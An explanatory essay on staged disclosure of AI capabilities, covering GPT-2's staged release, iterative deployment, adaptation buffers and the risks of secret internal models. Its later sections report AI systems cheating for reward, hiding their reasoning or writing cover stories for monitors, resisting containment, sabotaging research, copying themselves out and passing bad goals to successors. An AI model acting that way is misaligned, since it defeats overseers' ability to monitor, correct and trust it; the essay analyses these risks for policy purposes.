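# Can staged disclosure of AI capabilities prepare the public for coming systems?

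## What does it mean to disclose an AI capability in stages?

Staged disclosure means revealing an AI system's capabilities in steps, to wider and wider audiences, before the system's general release or separately from it. In the best-known early case, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, described a text generator called GPT-2 in 2019 and then took nine months to release the full version. In April 2026 its competitor Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. Companies that do this often say it gives society time to adapt. Whether it does depends on what a company reveals, who hears about it, and what those people can do with the knowledge.

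### Knowing about a system and using it

Disclosing a capability means saying or showing that it exists, while releasing it means letting people use it. A company can publish a model's test scores without letting anyone use the model. It can also sell a model without knowing everything the model can do. OpenAI (2024), for example, told a US government agency that it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology.

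Most of the vocabulary in this area describes release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release, the second level, means giving access in steps, by model size, feature or group of users. These steps can be cut short, as when the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in downloadable form 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version. A scale of access also does not distinguish systems that nobody outside the company has heard of from systems that the company has announced publicly. Solaiman's "fully closed" level covers both, although they are very different situations for anyone trying to prepare.

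A company usually has a model to itself for some time before releasing it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not outsiders have access. Many writers prefer the narrower definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, which counts only systems reserved exclusively for the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, drops that restriction because a model on public sale may also be writing the company's training code or generating data for its successor, and those uses matter for safety even when outsiders have access. The internal version may also differ from the one on sale. *Internal Deployment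 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research.

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model inside a company and the best one the public can use. People tend to measure it in months, which can mislead. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, notes that the same number of months contains a bigger jump in ability when progress speeds up. Patel also predicts that the gap will grow in months, since building safeguards and product interfaces slows a company's research without advancing it. The gap is already large. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than anything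 they have released. Such a gap may also become normal. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. If that half is right, the public will learn about the strongest systems only through disclosure.

### Forms of disclosure

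A company can disclose a capability in several ways, listed below roughly in order of how much they show outsiders, from least to most.

- A private briefing of a government. Anthropic informed the US government about Claude Mythos, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Officials learn what the company chooses to tell them, and everybody else learns nothing unless someone talks.
- A public forecast. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, the company said it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks) to start transforming the world within a few years. Everyone learns what the company expects, but nobody gets a fact to check about a particular system.
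- A published test result, often in a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks where its predecessor had managed two, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* relates from Anthropic's figures. Specialists learn the size of the jump, at least on that test. Lay readers learn that there was one.
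- A demonstration. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, as Mills recounts. Experts can check a proof for themselves. A demonstration need not reveal how often the model fails, however, and the company picks what to show. Solaiman mentions generated images presented to the public that showed only animals or human silhouettes.
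- Access for chosen partners. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others, for defensive security work. The partners find out what the model does to their own software.
- General release. Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5, its first widely available model of the Mythos class, to the public in June 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported. Anyone can now learn by trying, attackers included.

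A pre-announcement is a public statement, such as a forecast or an early test result, that a capability exists or is expected, made before the public can use it. A preview is a demonstration, or access for a selected group, before general release. Companies combine these forms, and the stages can overlap. With Mythos, Anthropic briefed officials, published a system card and gave partners access in the same spring.

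### What "prepare" can mean

Disclosing that AI can now find old software flaws quickly might prepare a hospital in three senses. An administrator who reads the disclosure might correctly expect faster and more frequent attacks. The administrator might also act on it, for example by replacing machines that no longer receive security updates. Or the hospital might become harder to harm, so that fewer attacks get through.

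One of these outcomes can happen without the others. The administrator may believe the warning but have no budget, or may spend the budget on the wrong machines. Good evidence that people heard and believed an announcement is therefore weak evidence that anyone is safer. A warning's usefulness also depends on its lead time, the interval between learning of a capability and having to cope with its wide availability. A week's lead time is of little use to an institution that buys equipment once a year. Breaking the news into small pieces could even backfire through habituation, in which people's response weakens as change arrives in small steps.

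### GPT-2 as the first deliberate case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on many topics, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the company's worries: misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and abusive posts at scale. OpenAI published a paper, samples and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and called the arrangement "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Nolan's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) reports that a few news outlets got to try a demo.

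The February post promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it put out the second size. The full sequence ran like this:

| 2019 | Size released (parameters) | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and samples |
| May | 355 million | Outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
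| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts, and a model agreement for sharing systems with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more of them generally meant more coherent text. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The stated purpose in May was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) also hoped the general public would use the time to get used to being a little more mistrustful of what it reads.

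Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger models with four institutions. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily statistical methods detect the models' text. Cornell University and a centre that studies terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at persuasion and propaganda. The standard agreement gave OpenAI 30 days to review a partner's manuscript and let it block publication, but only on safety grounds.

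Cornell researchers asked people whether news articles were credible. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a follow-up study that automated this selection, many readers who noticed mistakes explained them away. By November, OpenAI had average credibility scores of 6.07 out of ten for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest.

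In August the company had said that such findings made it more cautious. In November it cited the small final increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. Both readings are defensible. By comparing models of different sizes, a developer can estimate how much worse the next release could be than the last one, but can't establish that the last one was harmless.

Middlebury's team further trained copies of GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies and got consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector caught the largest model's text about 95% of the time. That was promising but not good enough, since the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

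To look for actual misuse, OpenAI monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found people talking about misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and it found no code or working operation. The talk had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted it. This is a mild example of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because the warning had reached the people it was about. The report acknowledges that states and sophisticated criminals do not plan in public forums, so its finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is fairly good evidence about amateurs but little evidence about anyone else.

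### The dispute over GPT-2

Machine-learning researchers reacted sharply. In early responses collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl thought that withholding the model inflated its reputation and prevented anyone from replicating it. An essay in The Gradient defended the decision on the grounds that AI research could not continue sustainably without considering how people might misuse a released model.

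Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, ended up undecided. In computer security, people who find a flaw customarily tell those who can fix it before telling the public, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Howard thought that publishing a powerful model without warning would resemble a "zero-day", an attack through a flaw nobody has had time to repair. Specialists had been warning about such models for a while, but hardly anyone took them seriously until OpenAI showed one working. Howard also estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost roughly $100,000, which a government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford but many small organisations trying to defend against one could not.

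Howard guessed that replication would take at least a couple of months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that month a team from Brown University published its own version. The lead time for a model of this kind was therefore closer to six months than nine. Vanya Cohen, a member of the Brown team, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large models are the best detectors of their own text. OpenAI's results partly contradict this, since its strongest detector used RoBERTa, a model of a different design, which outperformed a GPT-2 of equal size at the task. The detector did need examples of the large model's output to learn from, but OpenAI had been publishing those since May,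 so defenders could get much of what they needed without the model itself.

Of the three senses of "prepare", the case offers some evidence of action, mostly by researchers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington staged the release of their own text generator, Grover, and several groups began working on detection. There is no evidence that the public's expectations changed. Solaiman and colleagues only expressed a hope, and the Cornell surveys compared model sizes, not readers before and after the announcement. No one measured whether newspapers or online platforms became harder to fool. Staged release also did not spread far within the industry. As The Decoder describes, developers mostly turned to testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

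OpenAI has since changed its account of the episode. In 2024 it described an experiment that had given it the confidence to release the full model. Its 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* called the approach "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power, and traced it to an old belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. OpenAI now favours what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger systems so that the company and society learn from each. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later left the company, objected that the release was an early form of iterative deployment and that "none of it" rested on expecting a jump. Nolan also reports that Brundage feared the new account would make future concerns look alarmist until someone had overwhelming proof of danger.

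The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account, since they discuss spam and disinformation, not a sudden arrival of AGI. But OpenAI's account has some support too. Jack Clark, then its policy director, said in August 2019 that a field hoping to build AGI would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that GPT-2 was a way of generating one. This describes a rehearsal, though a field can also rehearse for a gradual future. The absence of visible misuse doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive, because nobody knows what would have followed a full release in February.

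## Why might early disclosure prepare people better than silence?

People who favour early disclosure rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most versions come down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems much more powerful than those the public knows are coming.
2. People and institutions adapt slowly.
3. They adapt only to what they can picture.
4. Disclosing a capability lets them picture it.
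5. Therefore people will be better prepared if they learn about coming systems earlier and in smaller steps.

Evidence could refute any of the four premises. The first is a forecast, and the second and third are claims about how minds and organisations work. The third is too strong as worded, because a hospital with backup generators can get through power cuts from causes nobody there imagined. The weaker claim that people adapt better to what they can picture is enough for the argument. The fourth premise depends heavily on the form of the disclosure, since a test score and a live demonstration leave very different impressions.

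Early disclosure might prepare people better than silence because it gives them more time to adapt and lets them adapt in smaller steps. Smaller steps help because someone who knows today's system can more easily imagine a slightly better one than a vastly better one, and because mistakes in handling a weak system do less harm. This reasoning depends on two assumptions that usually go unstated. People must use the extra time, and disclosure must not speed up the arrival of powerful systems enough to cancel it. Critics have concentrated on the second assumption.

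### OpenAI's case for gradual change

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". OpenAI said this would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, give governments time to regulate, and let everyone work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without real systems to look at.

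A forecast in the same document complicates this argument. OpenAI expected that, because AI might speed up its own development, even a transition that started slowly would go "pretty quickly in the final stages". The small steps would then come early, when people least need help adapting, and the big ones would come at the end.

By 2025 OpenAI's case was that if each system is a modest advance on the last, the current one is the best guide to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company allowed that a future model might be too risky for general release, in which case it might give the model only to trusted users, keep it in a controlled setting, or release things the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI did restrict GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch on 9 July 2026, although *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports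 that the US government had asked for the restriction.

Iterative deployment is supposed to teach both the company and society, but release is strictly necessary only for the company to learn how its system fails in real use. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi criticized this way of learning in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023). Mizrahi argued that nobody would accept a drug company selling a drug with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for it, and that AI companies should likewise test their products on informed volunteers first. That is a reasonable objection to using the public as testers, but it doesn't count against telling people early about what is coming, which a drug company can do years before it sells anything.

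Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the argument briefly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*), saying, "I think AI and surprise don't go together." Fridman had said that progress looked like a series of leaps from the outside, while to Altman it felt fairly continuous. Altman explained that OpenAI had chosen to talk about GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4, rather than build in secret until it reached GPT-5, so that people could think about governance before they had to decide in a rush. But he conceded that OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and said that perhaps it should release in smaller steps, though he didn't know what that would mean in practice. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he similarly said that a major update every couple of years would probably be too coarse for more capable models, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how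 to do better.

Fridman and Altman were probably both right. People inside a company see every intermediate version, so progress looks smooth to them, while everyone else sees only what the company announces. If the purpose is to prepare outsiders, how large each step looks to them is what matters. Companies have some reason to make the steps large, since Altman admitted that OpenAI, like its audience, enjoys milestones.

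In Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), Altman repeated that "AI and surprise don't go well together" and added a moral point, that OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built AGI "in a basement" while the rest of the world walked along blindfolded. The numbered premises need a moral premise like this one before they imply anything about what a company should do, because facts about adaptation can show that disclosure helps people prepare but not that a company owes them that help.

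### Sutskever's change of mind

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without first selling weaker products. In an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025, Sutskever gave the case for working in private and then explained why he had become less sure of it.

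The case for developing AI privately is that a company selling it has to compete in a "rat race" and accept difficult trade-offs, while one that stays out of the market can concentrate on research and "come out only when we are ready". Products also require computing power, engineers and sales staff. Even under the private plan, Sutskever expected to release the finished system gradually. He and OpenAI therefore disagreed less about whether to release AI in stages than about how advanced the first public system should be.

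Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". His reason was the third premise. He compared imagining future AI to imagining being old and frail. You can have a conversation about it, but then you return to a life in which it isn't true. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but he thought it couldn't compare with watching an AI do it. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. He believed that most people who work on AI can't picture the future systems either. He gave investment news as an example of information that conveys almost nothing, since people hear that a company has committed an enormous sum and don't know what to make of it.

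He also predicted that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, governments and the public will want to act, fierce competitors will start cooperating on safety, and AI companies will become much more cautious.

Sutskever offered this as a personal judgement, without data, and one of his own observations complicates it. He said current AI doesn't feel powerful because it makes mistakes. People who get to know current systems may therefore expect future ones to be clumsy too. If so, it would be most useful to show people the next system before it goes on sale, which supports previews more than ordinary product releases.

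Sutskever's point was about the effect on people who see AI, while Patel gave a reason to deploy it that concerns fixing the AI itself. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and Patel saw no reason why superhuman AI should be an exception.

He said only that the change of mind might affect SSI's plans. Nine months later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company, which had raised $7 billion, could be about to present its product.

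### How a society adapts

Picturing a capability is only the first step in preparing for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. Adaptation differs from restricting AI roughly as building flood defences differs from cutting carbon emissions.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes harm as a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation works on the last three steps. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance) and train people to recognise such emails (defence). It can also keep some false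 documents on its servers, so that any stolen data a thief sells is unreliable (remedy).

New capabilities keep arriving, so a society has to repeat a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Carry out the good ones and measure whether they work.

Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this resilience. Disclosure mostly helps with the first step. Early information gives people a more accurate understanding of a threat and more time for the other two steps. For instance, two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. Some useful information is available before a system exists, such as how much computing power a developer is using. The paper also recommends staged release to give society more time.

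The third step can fail even when everyone knows the risk. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues name three obstacles: too few people share an understanding of what to do, institutions lack the money or skill to do it, and countries fail to coordinate. Disclosure mainly helps with the first.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and reaching models that anyone can get. During that time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

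The buffer is temporary because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast, even though the best model gets more expensive to train every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Stopping the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls on more and more people, and she doubts it would work. She would rather use the buffer for things like training power grid operators and stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics.

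The two ways to lengthen a buffer are to delay the spread of the capability and to forecast it sooner. Disclosure can make earlier forecasts possible, even before the capability fully exists. In early 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. Her evidence included an OpenAI system card that described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If OpenAI had kept the test results to itself, the gap between its models and freely available ones would have been just as wide, but few people outside the company could have used it to prepare.

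Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several threats might arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the idea to misuse by people. She is less hopeful that it would work for machines smarter than humans, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to such machines.

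### How much notice is enough?

Different groups need different amounts of time. Notice allows a group to prepare fully only if

**lead time ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act**

where lead time counts from the announcement. Noticing includes working out that the news concerns you, which can take longer than hearing it.

In an invented example, an AI company announces that its unreleased model can imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording. A bank that lets customers log in by voice needs two months to realise that the announcement affects it, three to choose another login method and nine to install it, for a total of 14 months. Rival developers release a model with the same capability eight months after the announcement, six months before the bank is ready. If the company had told the bank four months earlier, the bank would have had 12 months to prepare, still two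 fewer than it needed.

The bank could make up those two months if the company, besides giving its warning four months earlier, also phoned the bank's head of security to explain the problem. The bank would no longer need two months to notice the problem, so it would have the full 12 months to do 12 months' work. The phone call alone would still leave it four months late, so in this example the bank needs both the call and the earlier warning.

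The bank's customers need much less notice. A family can agree on a password for emergency phone calls in an evening, so even a week is plenty. A regulator that takes three years to change a rule would be late in every scenario. Because these groups need such different amounts of time, it makes little sense to ask whether an announcement gave "society" enough.

A warning that misses the deadline can still help. The bank could lower the limit on transfers made after a voice login and accept the inconvenience for six months. An earlier warning isn't always better, though, because early warnings tend to be vaguer. If the bank heard four months sooner but the news was so uncertain that its directors argued about it for four extra months, it would gain nothing.

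### Would a company that wanted gradual change slow down?

In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Scott Alexander pointed out that OpenAI was not doing what its own reasoning implied. A company that wanted society to adjust step by step would release a system, wait until people had adapted to it and safety researchers had learned what they could, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. A bank that responded to the first system by looking for a new login method would barely have started choosing one when the second appeared.

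Alexander's deeper complaint was that OpenAI's research meant dangerous systems would arrive sooner. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their forecast for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. If they were right, safety researchers had lost 12 of the 20 years they expected to have before it arrived, though Alexander suspected the forecasters were overreacting.

OpenAI had not answered this directly, so Alexander reconstructed three defences from debates on the subject:

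- **The race.** A careful company with a two-year lead can spend it only once. It should hurry now and slow down later, when there are dangerous systems to study, because if it slows now less careful rivals will catch up.
- **Computing power.** Fast research now uses up the easy improvements in method. Later progress will then depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If researchers hold back, an AI might one day find all those improvements at once and leap ahead.
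- **The fire alarm.** Sooner or later an AI will do something frightening enough to make governments act. It would be better for that to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and going faster now might widen the interval.

Alexander doubted all three defences. The leads had not lasted, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months and start-ups soon produced rivals to OpenAI's image generator. Safety researchers told Alexander they already had enough work with existing systems. Each defence also assumes that companies now in a hurry will become responsible when the stakes and the profits are higher.

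This is a persuasive criticism of OpenAI's claim to favour a gradual transition. How long people have to prepare depends on both when powerful systems arrive and when people hear about them, and a company influences both. OpenAI partly conceded the point in its 2023 statement, which said that a slower transition is easier to make safe and that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments, partly to give society time. But it placed those moments in the future. OpenAI could fairly reply that a company that slows down alone gives people extra time only if its rivals are well behind or slow down too.

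The narrower case for disclosure still holds whether or not the pace of research is right. If a company is going to do the research anyway, outsiders gain nothing from learning the results late, unless early disclosure would lead others to speed up their own work.

### Do releases speed up competitors?

Releasing AI models early can speed up competition between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regards this as one of the main effects of ChatGPT. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he calls its release a "starting gun" that set off a huge increase in interest and spending. Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's outputs, or study it to work out how its makers built it. If the leading companies release models as soon as they are ready, others start doing the same. In 2023, OpenAI itself listed "accelerating an unsafe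 race" among the harms that might make it change its plans.

A company that discloses a capability without releasing the model withholds the outputs that rivals would copy, but it still gives them some information. Sutskever told Patel that when one company succeeds with a new approach, the others won't know how it works, but they will know that "something different is possible" and will start looking for it.

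Suppose the AI company in the bank example announces publicly four months earlier, and the news spurs rivals to finish three months sooner than they otherwise would. The bank gains only one month to prepare. If the rivals finished five months sooner, the bank would have a month less than if the company had waited. So announcing earlier helps only when it brings wide availability forward by less than the extra notice.

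The size of the effect is guesswork, but there are two reasons to think it is smaller than the ChatGPT case suggests. First, companies leak. Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI was "not a good company at keeping secrets". Rivals follow rumours closely and banks mostly don't, so when a secret leaks, official silence mainly keeps slower-moving institutions like banks uninformed. Second, ChatGPT alerted companies and investors who were not yet competing seriously. By 2026 the leading developers were already racing to match one another, so one more announcement probably changes their plans less.

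Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, provided that OpenAI uses it "in part to figure out when to stop". He worries about the assumption that progress will be continuous. GPT-3, GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, each looked to him like a plausible break with what came before, and he expects the most important breaks to come later, perhaps just as existing safety measures stop working. A public used to a series of harmless releases would have little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous. He also thinks that OpenAI releases models primarily for business reasons, and that the safety case for doing so is, for now, "essentially a coincidence". If he is right, the company's habit of releasing early is little evidence of what it would do with a model that was both profitable and dangerous.

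## What goes wrong when capabilities are kept quiet?

A company that thought a model was too dangerous to sell or too valuable to share could keep using it internally without telling anyone. The most detailed argument against such secrecy is *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over an AI company's research and people can lose control of them. The group expects the first company to build AGI to try to hide it for months while using it to build something stronger. The company's leaders would fear that disclosure might provoke a public backlash, prompt rivals to speed up, or lead officials to shut the project down.

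### How secrecy could do harm

When a project is secret, hardly anyone can check the company's judgement. The AI Futures Project imagines a few dozen people in a sealed-off part of the company working out whether the newest systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials reads their reports and decides which worries to act on. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, but after doing calculations and arguing for a while, they concluded that it was safe. The AI Futures Project expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but with fewer calculations, because nobody has anything like the laws of physics for predicting what goals a trained system will end up with.

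The shortage of checkers matters even if the company never releases the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written in January 2025 by an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, describes three dangers that don't involve customers. Thieves can steal the model, and employees can misuse it. The model itself, working as an agent inside the company, may also pursue goals nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself onto outside computers. Safety tests just before release come too late to prevent these. Part of this warning has since come true. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

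Secrecy also gives the people who know about a capability an advantage over everyone else. Long before anyone tries to seize a government, a company's lawyers will want its best AI to help them win lawsuits, and its press office will want help against critics. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might ask the AI how to avoid trial. The 2025 post rejects its writer's earlier view that it would be enough for well-meaning people to build AGI first, and predicts that even they would be tempted to abuse their position. This argument is more speculative than the one about checking because it assumes AI far more capable than the people it is used against.

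When capabilities are kept quiet, people who don't know about them plan for weaker systems than the ones that exist. METR gives the example of image generators. Companies put safeguards on the public versions, but a version without them can produce a convincing photograph of almost anything. People who don't know this have less reason to be suspicious of a shocking picture, and may believe the first forgery they see.

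The longer a company keeps its progress quiet, the more its next release will surprise people outside, who have had no intermediate versions to practise on. Suppose the length of task an AI can complete doubles every six months, and a company releases and announces nothing for a year. Its next public model will handle tasks four times as long as the last one could. If the hidden models speed up the company's research so that each doubling takes three months, the same year ends in a sixteenfold jump.

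### Is it safer to hold a model back?

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, from mid-2026, argues that announcing a model but delaying its release is often less cautious than it sounds. The dangerous decision comes earlier, when a company lets one model help build the next. If the first model has bad goals, it can pass them on to its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, the successor may be able to hide the problem, and competition will be pushing the company to release it anyway.

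Delaying release does not affect that decision, but it leaves the public further behind, keeps the best AI in fewer hands, and deprives outside safety researchers of a model to study. The post therefore advises companies not to delay release unless they also slow down development and internal use. For models that can automate AI research, it suggests releasing them to the public before the company uses them in its own research, the reverse of the usual order. The author calls this advice tentative, but also concludes from it that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, which many security specialists would reject.

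Those specialists would have good reasons. An attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital has to repair them all, and Mythos was far better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. A few months in which only defenders have such a model could prevent real harm. The AI Futures Project concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It also describes a more ambitious strategy in which a company never releases its best model, so that defenders always have a better one than attackers can get. This would be expensive and take discipline, and if the company ever gave up, the public would face a large jump in capabilities. Biology may call for more caution than computer security because defence against a pathogen is harder, although a company can also train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much.

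Release helps rivals too. They can train their own models on a released model's answers, and they can also use it to do their research. The AI Futures Project calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing. It brings dangerous systems closer for everybody and shrinks the lead that a careful company might have used to work on safety.

The 2026 post nevertheless guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback. The 2025 post argues that the race is largely happening anyway. Its author once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals hurry, and now thinks they will hurry regardless. The Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress, which was supposed to oversee it, but not from the Soviet Union. That is a good reason to doubt that secrecy keeps a rival government from finding out about a capability, but it is less convincing about smaller companies, which have no spy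 agencies. As Sutskever pointed out, a published result could still set them looking for the same method. It could also help them raise money for the search.

The safer choice therefore depends on the danger. Holding a model back from customers makes sense if the worry is that criminals will misuse it in the next few months, but it doesn't address the risk that a company will let an untrustworthy model build its successor.

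### What disclosure without release avoids

A company that announces a capability but keeps the model to itself avoids some of the costs of release.

| Cost of releasing a model | If the company only announces the capability |
|---|---|
| Attackers use the model | They can't, but they learn that such a model is possible and worth stealing |
| Rivals train on its answers | They have no answers to train on |
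| Rivals use it for their own research | They can't |
| Rivals race harder | They still might |

METR asks companies to publish rules saying when they will disclose dangerous capabilities, and to protect employees who report that a company is breaking those rules. It doesn't ask companies to announce everything immediately, because thieves are less likely to try to steal a model they haven't heard of. METR compares the problem to a newly found software flaw, which a responsible researcher doesn't publish the same day.

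Announcing a capability without releasing the model also gives up some of the benefits of release. Outsiders can't find failures the company missed, and the company still has sole use of the model. Giving selected partners access helps, but the AI Futures Project guesses that under arrangements like Project Glasswing, the public still loses most of what it would gain from full release.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed a compromise. Companies would publish their best internal test scores once these passed a certain level. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough, and let employees criticise it in public without permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The group thinks this could multiply the brainpower spent on checking by ten to a thousand, though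 the same few people would still make the decisions.

Some of these measures are riskier than others. Publishing a test score reveals very little that a thief or a rival could use, and it gives newspapers and regulators something more reliable than rumour. Giving ten thousand researchers access is much riskier. Companies could watch for misuse, but some of those researchers would work with competitors or talk to them.

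### How large is the gap?

In 2025 the AI Futures Project guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it. Two prominent cases in 2026 were quicker. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February and announced the model in April. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August and announced on 8 September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In both cases the public heard about the model long before getting access to it. But outsiders can date only the capabilities that companies have chosen to reveal, so the evidence leaves out any that have been kept secret for a long time.

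Mills's Axios article of 24 November is the best account of what remained hidden in late 2026. According to its sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The sources said that the models did not yet surpass people in virtually every field, but that recent advances had shocked researchers and the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

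Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. First, companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and earns rewards for success. This makes models more capable but also better at cheating for the reward. Second, companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the people monitoring them.

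Some of the employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through specialised products. The best AI would then be available only to its makers, as the AI Futures Project warned. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". METR made the same point in 2025.

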